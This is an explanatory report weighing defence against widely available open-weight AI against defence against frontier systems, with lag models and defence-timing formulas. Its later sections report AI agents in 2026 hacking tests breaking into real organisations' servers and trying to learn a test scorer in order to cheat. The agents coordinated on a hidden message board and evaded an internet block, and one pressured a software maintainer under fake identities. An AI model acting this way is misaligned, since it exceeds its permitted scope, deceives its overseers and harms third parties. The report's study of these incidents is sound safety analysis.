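# Defending against widely available AI rather than the frontier

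## What the frontier, the floor and a guardian are

Most debate about AI safety concerns the most advanced AI systems, which a handful of companies build and run on their own computers. Some people think the practical danger comes instead from systems that anyone can download or run cheaply. If they are right, those who guard against harmful AI need only stay ahead of what is widely available, and can treat the most advanced systems as a preview of what everyone will have later. Others think the most advanced systems are the greater danger. The answer affects who should get a new model first, whether companies should publish their models at all, and how fast hospitals and power companies have to fix their software.

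Computer security gives the clearest case. In September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced that its model GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test on a hardened web browser. The model combined flaws into an attack that let it run commands on the underlying machine when the browser opened a single file. This is OpenAI's own account, but outside testers also measured a large improvement, with limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, but it solved none in the hardest class.

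Anyone can download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but nobody outside OpenAI can download Astra. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3's security skills match those of the best undownloadable models of six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a downloadable model will have something like Astra's skill within months. If OpenAI's safeguards work, no criminal can use Astra to attack a hospital, so a hospital planning its security budget now should prepare for GLM-5.3 and its successors. If the safeguards fail, or if Astra does damage that no user asked for, the hospital should have prepared for Astra instead.

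### The two levels and the gap between them

The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, including those that a developer has not released. Unreleased systems count because they can already do good or harm. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, moved the frontier even though hardly anyone could use it. *Claude Mythos #2*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that when the American company Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it kept it from the public and gave it to a group of large companies and over 40 further organisations that maintain important software.

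The frontier has since moved again. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI ran that test with the models' safeguards switched off, so it measured what they can do without those safeguards, which is more than an ordinary customer can get from them.

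The *floor* is the capability available to almost anyone at a given time. Open-weight models mostly set it. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output, and an *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The term "open source" properly implies that the developer has also published the training code and data, which few do. A *closed model* is reachable only through its developer, who can monitor use, block users and withdraw it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven degrees of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with all their code and data. The most important division for this report is in the middle of that scale, where the weights become downloadable.

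Users can raise the floor without a new model release by building software that steers an existing model through a task. In the trade magazine article *More Mythos-like models are coming* (SC Media), Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said this software made more difference in his firm's tests than the choice of model. He also warned against reading too much into one good score. An open-weight model had beaten leading closed ones at detecting a common type of flaw, but he thought no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack.

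So the floor varies by skill, and sometimes by problem. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes how the security company AISLE showed several smaller models the pieces of code in which Mythos had found flaws. All eight models tested on one flaw recognised it. On another flaw, one small open model reconstructed the whole attack while a second called the code safe. Recognising a flaw in a short extract is also much easier than finding it in an entire operating system.

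The *lag* is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and the same capability reaching the floor. The *lead* is how far the frontier is ahead of the floor, which people state in either months or capability. In an invented example, the frontier starts at 100 points of capability and gains 2 points a month, and the floor follows the same path six months later. At month 12, the frontier is at 124 points and the floor is at 112, so the lead is 12 points. It is also six months, because the floor will reach 124 at month 18.

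If both lines climb at 4 points a month, still six months apart, the vertical gap doubles to 24 points, because it equals the monthly gain multiplied by the lag. A claim that the gap "is steady" can therefore be true in months but false in points. The lag in months matters to a hospital that needs time to install repairs, but a defender who counts on having a stronger AI than the attacker cares about the difference in points.

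Real measurements come in both forms. The research institute Epoch AI, for instance, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its general index of capability. Developers release models one at a time, so capability rises in steps, and the two measures rarely convert into each other as neatly as in the example. Such figures also usually count from a closed model's release date, so they understate the lag if the developer had the model working earlier.

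A *guardian* is an AI system, together with the people who run it, whose task is to prevent or limit harm done by other AI systems or their users. Anthropic's partners became guardians when they used Mythos to find and repair flaws. A guardian does not have to use a frontier model. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The definition includes people because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone acts on it. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 suspected flaws in 281 open-source projects. By late May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and 97 repairs had gone into the software, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have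 never been checked* (2026).

### Why nobody can take back an open release

A model's weights are files, and anyone who has them can copy them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequences by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if the company stopped offering it.

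Websites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers. A determined person can still get a copy from somebody who kept one. Licence terms are an even weaker barrier. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

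A developer that releases a model's weights loses several kinds of control over each copy, starting with monitoring. Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's computers, where other programs can look for signs of abuse, whereas requests to a downloaded model can stay on the user's machine. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests indirect substitutes, such as studying the abuse of comparable closed models or inspecting altered versions that people post in public, but acknowledges that these miss much of the use. Without monitoring and accounts, the developer cannot block users. It also cannot withdraw the model or make anyone install a safer version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also lists rate limits and the investigation of abuse among the lost controls. A developer can publish a filter for harmful requests along with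 the weights, but the filter is a separate program that users can choose not to run.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and because this training changes the weights, every copy of the model includes it. But the ability to fulfill those requests also stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can change whether the model refuses. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI judged that such training is often easy to reverse, and refusals barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. Casper and colleagues conclude that protections against tampering can at best make safeguards laborious to remove.

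Even in a closed model, refusal is only one layer of protection. Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts in OpenAI's own test set to trick it into forbidden help with attacks. Other layers have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so, and an open release gives up those layers. Closed models are vulnerable too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested. But the developer of a closed model can at least fix a vulnerability for all users at once.

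Open-weight models are useful partly because of the permanence that worries security officials. A hospital can run one on its own machines, keep patient data inside the building, and know that no supplier will change or discontinue the model.

### Whose floor?

Which models are "available to almost anyone" depends on what resources we assume that person has. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face in 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others. A person with one graphics card can run the smaller of these. The strongest open-weight models are too large for even a good home computer, but smaller ones can still be of some use to an attacker. For example, gpt-oss-20b, one of the models that recognised the flaw in AISLE's experiment, can run on a good home computer.

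A group that rents servers can run those as well, and each attempt costs little. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised rates, one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models in its comparison. The person with one graphics card could also afford to pay a company that hosts the model, but the company could then watch their requests and cut them off, which is part of what they wanted to avoid.

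A well-funded criminal organisation can hire specialists to adapt the model, run it hundreds of times, and have an expert step in wherever it gets stuck. AISI thought that better surrounding software, a larger budget or a human steering the model could each have improved the results of its December test, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe a potential attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Only infrastructure and money directly affect which model the attacker can run, while the other four determine what the attacker gets out of it. A school worried about bored teenagers and a grid operator worried about professional extortion therefore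 face different floors on the same day. The lag is shorter for the grid operator, so a figure for the lag means little unless it is tied to a particular defender.

### Three dangers and four positions

Misuse, the most familiar danger, occurs when a person uses an AI system to do harm. It can happen with any model people can access. The developer of a closed model can hinder misuse, but nobody can do so once someone has downloaded a copy of a model.

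An AI system can also do harm that no user asked for. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI afterwards built a similar test with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. This is modest evidence that the problem has shrunk, because OpenAI was testing its own models under artificial conditions. The danger exists even before anyone outside the developer has access to a model, so OpenAI applies its precautions during development as well as after release. It also exists at the floor, where people can run open-weight models as agents with nobody watching.

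The remaining danger is that the owners of the leading systems abuse the power these systems give them over competitors, customers or governments. This danger comes from frontier systems and grows with their lead over other systems. For this reason, Casper and colleagues count the decentralisation of power among the benefits of open-weight models. Keeping the strongest models closed makes misuse harder, but it also leaves their owners with more power over everyone else.

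People who weigh these dangers differently hold four positions. Supporters of defending against the floor think guardians need only stay ahead of what anyone can get, and should use the lag between the frontier and the floor to prepare. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this lag an adaptation buffer. Their main opponents think the most advanced systems are the threat, because those systems or their owners can do great harm before the same capabilities reach the floor. Advocates of restriction want to keep dangerous capabilities from reaching the floor, because attackers change their methods faster than a hospital can change its defences. Advocates of open defence, including Hugging Face's chief executive Clem Delangue, want as many defenders as possible to have capable models, so that a system that has stopped one attack can stop many more.

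## The case for defending against the floor

The view that guardians need only stay ahead of what anyone can get is mainly an argument about misuse. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. Most people who would use AI to do mass harm cannot get frontier systems, or cannot use them without the developer watching.
2. The frontier shows what those people will be able to do later.
3. Defenders can have the same capabilities earlier.
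4. Defenders can use that head start to build protection and have it in place before the capability reaches the floor.
5. So a guardian has to exceed the floor by some margin, but does not have to match the frontier.

The claim about access is qualified with "most" because there are exceptions. Just Security reported in 2026 that at least one group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. An intelligence service might steal a model outright, though few extortion gangs or terrorist cells could. A supporter of the view can accept that a few capable states need separate treatment.

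Some evidence suggests that defenders who get a model early make use of it. Anthropic gave Mythos to its partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, whose terms excluded Chinese and Russian firms. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that within six months, firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to Chinese firms, with the largest increase in high-impact flaws. Anthropic chose large American firms, so some of the difference may be due to existing differences between the two groups.

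The argument depends most on the premise that protection can be in place in time. If that premise were false and the others true, defenders would know what was coming and have better tools than the attackers, but would still be unprotected when the attack came. It is also the premise that AI developers can do least about. Anthropic can open an account for a software company in a day, but it cannot make a thousand hospitals install the company's repair. According to Aspen Digital, Mythos and the other new models of 2026 found more flaws and found them faster, but this did not speed up repairs.

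### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Much of the argument goes back to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which analyzes what happens as training an AI model gets cheaper. Training a program to label pictures with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Two trends explain the fall in cost. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar roughly every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for this kind of task about every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or about 160 in four years, which is close to the 200-fold fall from $1,000 to $5.

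In the formal model, a developer spends an amount of money *i* on computing power for training. Hardware determines the number of operations *b* that the money buys, so b = h(i). Algorithms determine the performance *p* that the finished AI model gets from those operations, so p = a(b). Combining the two gives p = a(h(i)). Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, so the same *i* gives a higher *p* next year than this year.

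Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of that improvement. The access effect raises the floor, because reaching a given level of performance takes less money and more people can afford it. The performance effect raises the frontier at the same time, because every developer, including the biggest spenders, gets a better model for the same spending.

In an invented example, a dangerous capability would cost $1 billion to train at today's efficiency, and efficiency improves tenfold each period. A company that spends $100 million per model reaches the capability after one period, a company that spends $1 million reaches it after three, and a group of hobbyists with $10,000 reaches it after five. By the time the hobbyists reach it, the $100 million company can train with 10,000 times the effective computing power the capability requires.

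The example also shows why large investors usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. If a capability appears only above some level of performance, the developer with the best-performing model is the first to pass that level. But dangerous capabilities may not always require a large investment. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, a language model from the same year, and tools like it could matter for biological weapons. A developer can also fail to notice what its model can do until the public is using it.

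The basic model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone learns of new methods at once, and that people use only AI models they have trained themselves. In reality, the leading companies have raised their spending quickly and keep their best methods secret, which lengthens their lead. Publishing an AI model's weights shortens that lead, because others can then use the model without paying to train it. Published weights mostly set today's floor, so the basic model explains why the floor rises better than it predicts when.

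Pilz and colleagues thought leaders could use their advantage for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. Even a leader whose model is barely better can run far more copies of it. They expected this to work best against individuals and worst against states, which can train models close to the frontier. In some fields it might not work at all. For example, a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one.

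They also doubted that companies would build such defences unprompted, so they advised governments to contract leading developers to build them. Money would not be enough, because a defensive system may also need permission to enter sensitive networks and act there without waiting for a human, which brings its own risks. A system that protects people from manipulation may have to read their private messages. And if the most advanced models prove hard to control, nobody can safely use them for defence.

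### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that the falling cost of AI capabilities makes nonproliferation the wrong way for governments to address misuse.

Toner agrees with her opponents that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release an engineered disease, that some people will try, that society cannot reliably stop them, and that a single success could be catastrophic. Many people conclude that dangerous models must never spread, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have set out a programme for preventing this. Toner thinks the conclusion does not follow, because any given capability gets cheaper over time.

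Her argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is tied to whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. For example, a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has a frontier target and can concentrate on the few developers with enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is tied to one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. An old model with that ability is still dangerous after better ones exist.

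A policy that tries to control a fixed capability therefore has to cover more people every year. Toner says that something that once required a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective.

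Some tools that fail against a fixed capability can still work at the frontier. Export controls cannot stop a person from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit how many countries can build clusters of several hundred thousand.

Since the capability will spread anyway, Toner wants society to use the time before then to adapt. Her adaptation buffer starts when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. The buffer can therefore be longer than the lag between the first model with the capability and wide availability. If a reliable forecast comes three months before the first model has the capability, and the capability is widely available six months after that model, defenders have nine months.

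Limited restrictions can lengthen the buffer by delaying its end, and Toner approves of the existing pattern in which companies keep frontier models closed and open equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasting can start the buffer earlier. Her example is trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

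However, restricting a new model to selected users delays its benefits, including lifesaving ones, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The restriction also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the model is as powerful as its developer claims.

In a footnote, Toner considers the idea that defenders can use the newest model against anything less advanced. GPT-6-level defence might stop GPT-5-level hacking, for example, or Claude 5 might help develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of using the buffer well. Her case therefore relies less on the guardian's superior AI than the numbered argument does, and more on the time the buffer provides.

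In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Toner said that cyberdefence depends less on what the most advanced model can do than on getting finished tools to the people who run water plants and power grids, many of whom know little about AI. Many of her suggestions for biology, such as screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks, need no AI. She offers these as rough ideas because she isn't an expert in either field.

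Some organisations will struggle to use even finished AI tools. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes those with little money and old computer systems, which face stronger attackers but cannot adopt AI defences. If a small hospital is in that position, an excellent AI defence somewhere else does not protect its patients.

Toner does not claim that the strategy will succeed. If AI advances very fast, society may have to handle several new kinds of misuse at once, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, and she is pessimistic about society's chances. A single threat could also overwhelm the defences. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer of time to prepare. Even if AI eventually favours defenders, she expects a dangerous transition period, because a disaffected teenager can start using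 a new model faster than thousands of infrastructure companies can overhaul their old software.

She also excludes AI takeover, the danger that AI systems escape human control. People have long experience adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

The blogger Scott Alexander is more willing to extend the argument to takeover. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he supposes that closed models are aligned, meaning they reliably do what people want, while open-weight models are dangerous. The closed models would then have about six months to warn people and prepare, and would keep an advantage afterwards. But he also says nobody knows how to align AI. If the closed models are not aligned, their six-month lead makes matters worse.

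### What defenders can do with the time

A buffer is useful only if people know how to use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to work that out. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" breaks the path to harm into five steps. A developer builds a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Most AI safety policy acts on the first two steps, such as by training models to refuse or keeping them closed. Adaptation acts on the last three. It can make dangerous use harder or less attractive (avoidance), stop the use from causing the initial harm (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy).

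One of their cases is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Suppose the target is an electricity grid. The dangerous use is the attack, the initial harm is that part of the grid goes down, and the wider damage includes deaths in places that depend on electricity. For avoidance, countries can agree to help each other trace and prosecute attackers, and can get better at spotting intruders early. For defence, grid operators can use AI to find and repair flaws in their software, and can share information about attacks. For remedy, hospitals can keep backup power, operators can rehearse restarting the grid, and compensation schemes can spread the cost.

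Only some of these measures, such as finding flaws before attackers do, depend on the defender having better AI than the attacker. A hospital's backup generator works equally well whichever model the attackers used. Remedies like this therefore make sense for anyone unsure how far widely available AI lags behind the frontier. They help less against harm that spreads by itself or can't be reversed, such as a pandemic.

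Bernardi and colleagues recommend a repeating cycle in which society identifies risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. They don't argue for the merits of the particular measures they list. The cycle can be slow. In their own comparison, society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. They also recommend that governments encourage AI companies to develop defensive AI and give others access to it, and they cite Pilz and colleagues on the lag that would give defenders an advantage.

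### Saxe and the model nobody watches

The security researcher Joshua Saxe reached a similar position in 2026 by thinking about what deters attackers. He writes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a criminal who used a closed model had to trick the model into helping and keep setting up fake accounts. Even if that worked, the developer kept logs, and anyone who later discovered the attack could use them to learn the criminal's methods, goals and targets.

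Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 removed that problem. Saxe called it the first open-weight model widely regarded as able to carry out long tasks on its own. He wrote that many users thought it was as good, or nearly as good, as the closed models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at the coding and command-line work that makes up most hacking. He thought it would be trivial to retrain the model to accept any request. A group could run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips, and smaller versions would need less hardware.

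He expected a black market to form around such models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords. Criminals would rent access to a private model and buy software to steer it. One person could then supervise several AI agents as they broke into a network and spread through it, or run many romance scams at once in fluent language.

Saxe's point about logs strengthens the argument's first premise. A criminal may prefer a weaker model that nobody monitors to a stronger one whose use is logged, so many attackers may keep using models at the floor even when they could open an account to use a frontier model.

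He was writing when defenders had lost access to the best model, and so lacked the earlier access that the argument depends on. On June 12, 2026, after Amazon told White House officials about a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable, the White House imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that Anthropic withdrew both products because complying was so complicated. Lawfare reported that officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

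Saxe thought this was backwards. Anthropic ran Mythos on its own servers, with staff watching for abuse around the clock, while anyone could download GLM-5.2 for free. He wanted the best models to go to security teams and the companies that sell them products, even if attackers sometimes got access too. Uren (2026) made a similar argument that month in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just warned of AI-assisted attacks. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such capabilities from malicious people.

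Saxe's evidence only weakly supports his conclusion. He relied on users' impressions of GLM-5.2, and one reader replied that the DeepSeek V4 models had already seemed powerful without becoming popular among criminals. Saxe also wrote that defenders were fixing flaws found by frontier models far faster than attackers were exploiting new ones. That may be true, but there was still a huge backlog of unrepaired flaws that Mythos had reported. His expectation that open-weight models would keep getting more dangerous has held up better. In November, thezvi reported in *AI #193* that GLM-5.3 could compromise the Firefox browser, though this does not show that criminals were doing the same.

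### The condition in symbols

We can now say exactly what has to be true for the strategy to work. Let C(t) be the capability of the frontier at time *t*, and let L be the lag in months. The floor at time *t* is the frontier as it stood L months earlier, which is C(t − L). Let G(t) be the capability of the guardian's AI, *m* the margin by which it has to exceed the attacker's, and D the time it takes to build a defence and install it where it is needed. The strategy then requires that

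G(t) ≥ C(t − L) + m

and

D < L.

In the previous section's invented example, the frontier gains 2 points a month and reaches 124 at month 12, when the floor, six months behind, is at 112. If the guardian needs a 5-point margin over the floor, it must score 117, which the frontier reached at month 8.5. So the guardian can use a model three and a half months behind the frontier.

The two conditions interact, because the floor keeps rising while defenders work. Suppose they build a monitoring system with the best model of month 12, at 124 points, and take five months to install it. Five months is less than the lag of six. But by month 17 the floor is at 122, the defence needs 127, and the system is out of date on the day it starts running. If the frontier gains *r* points a month, the real limit for a defence of this kind is

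D ≤ L − m/r,

which here is 6 − 5/2, or three and a half months. Any time that defenders spend waiting for access counts towards D. They also have to begin the next version before the current one falls behind. A repaired software flaw is different, because it stays repaired however good the attacker's model becomes, so for repairs it is enough that D is less than L.

Faster progress loosens this limit, as long as the lag in months and the margin in points stay the same. At a gain of 4 points a month, defenders would have 4.75 months. Toner's fear of fast progress is still reasonable, because such progress may also shorten the lag or leave the same overworked staff to handle several dangers at once.

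The margin is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. It could be negative where defenders have other advantages, such as knowing their own systems or running many more copies of a model. In parts of biology, it could be larger than any lead a developer will ever have. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* concludes that once attackers have comparable models, the relative capability of the two sides decides the race.

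*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models a developer, a defender and an attacker as players in a game, also finds that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides rather than on AI's overall capability. It adds a reason to expect a positive margin in computer security: a defender has to build and test a repair, while an attacker only has to turn the flaw into an attack. Suppose both need 10 days to find a flaw, after which the attacker needs 2 more days and the defender 20. If AI cuts the search to one day for both, the attacker's total falls from 12 days to 3 and the defender's from 30 to 21, so the attacker becomes four times as fast and the defender less than one and a half times as fast. Giving defenders the model first can make up for this, and it was the developer's best choice in 80–95% of the simulated cases. Those cases used estimates from a structured poll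 of language models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it would be best in practice.

Treating L as one known number is also a simplification. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, replaces it with two deadlines. Defenders get a model first, and the developer releases it to everyone after a fixed period τ. Meanwhile a well-resourced adversary looks for a substitute by theft, copying or a rival's release, and finds one after a random time T<sub>S</sub>. Defenders finish installing their protection after a random time T<sub>P</sub>. The early access gives them an exclusive head start only if

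T<sub>P</sub> < min(T<sub>S</sub>, τ),

that is, if they finish before whichever deadline comes first.

Commey assumes that each random event is equally likely to happen in any given month, however long people have already waited. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, the chance that defenders finish in time is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>).

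Commey assumes, rather than measures, a baseline λ of 0.95, which means an adversary takes a little over a year on average to find another way in. With a six-month window and an average installation time of six months, the formula gives defenders a 52% chance of success. Doubling the window to a year raises it to 64%. Halving the installation time to three months instead raises it to 74%. Faster installation helps more because a longer window also gives the adversary more time.

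## The case that the frontier itself is the threat

The conditions in the previous section compare the guardian with the floor. People who think the most advanced systems are the greater danger reject that comparison. They argue that the most dangerous system at any given moment is probably the newest one, running on its developer's computers before anyone outside has seen it. The developer's staff don't yet know what it can do, and may have switched off its safeguards to test it.

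The guardian's opponent then has capability C(t) instead of C(t − L), so the guardian needs

G(t) ≥ C(t) + m.

The frontier includes every system in existence, so G(t) cannot exceed C(t), and the condition can hold only if the margin *m* is zero or negative. In the running example, a guardian with 117 points at month 12 is 5 points above the floor but 7 points below the frontier. The guardian also loses its head start, because if the first system with the capability causes the harm, defenders have only whatever warning they got from a forecast.

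A frontier system could cause harm if it acts on its own, if outsiders misuse or steal it, or if its owner abuses it. Most of the evidence is about systems that acted on their own, and it comes mainly from the summer of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own environment with no internet access and no contact with the others. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible.

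OpenAI later reported that agents left messages for one another in a service that was only supposed to supply them with software. They also used that service to reach the internet, where they found working login credentials for Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of its computers and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from one server to high-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

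The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. This is very close to what the frontier view predicts, because nobody outside OpenAI could have studied the model before it attacked Hugging Face.

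OpenAI also gave access to three investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board joined quickly, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical.

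The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. They already knew how to produce the flag for any task, but they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automatic scorer would also check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got the flag, so the attack could not have improved their results.

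Working together made the agents more capable. They divided up the work, shared tools, and sometimes risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. The investigators thought that a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the results, even if it ran for a long time. A score like the 124 points in the example measures one copy of a model, so it understates what a developer can do by running thousands of copies. Few people who download an open-weight model can afford to run it on that scale.

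The agents also attacked OpenAI, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. This is the more alarming part for people who worry about AI takeover, because a system that controlled its developer's computers might disable the monitoring, hide copies of itself or interfere with the training of its successor. The July agents had the much smaller aim of passing a test, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls the incident a "warning shot".

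The attack happened under conditions that OpenAI's customers never get. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software in its public products could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computers outside its task. But developers have to test new models without these safeguards to find out what the models can do, so the danger will recur with each new model unless the test environments are secure.

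### The other incidents that summer

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude's task in these tests was to break into a fictional company's network, and it was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment.

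The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised that the company was real, but continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
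| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

These breaches provide little evidence about the danger of superior capability. Claude used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. A weaker model might have done the same, so a defender prepared for widely available AI might have stopped Claude. But many organisations are not prepared even for that. Neither of the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

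The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

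Sol's two actions occurred in one run, so the other nine runs involved Mythos 5, about a fifth of its 43 runs. That fraction is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going outside it. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because Mythos 5 sometimes went outside the task when it had everything it needed. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

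All these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, where the developer or tester had told the agent to break into something and had removed some safeguards, so they don't show how often frontier systems would attack anyone during ordinary work. But such behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. At OpenAI the misbehaviour began in training, where one agent tried to get around its internet block to get files it needed for an ordinary spreadsheet task.

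### Outsiders with a frontier model

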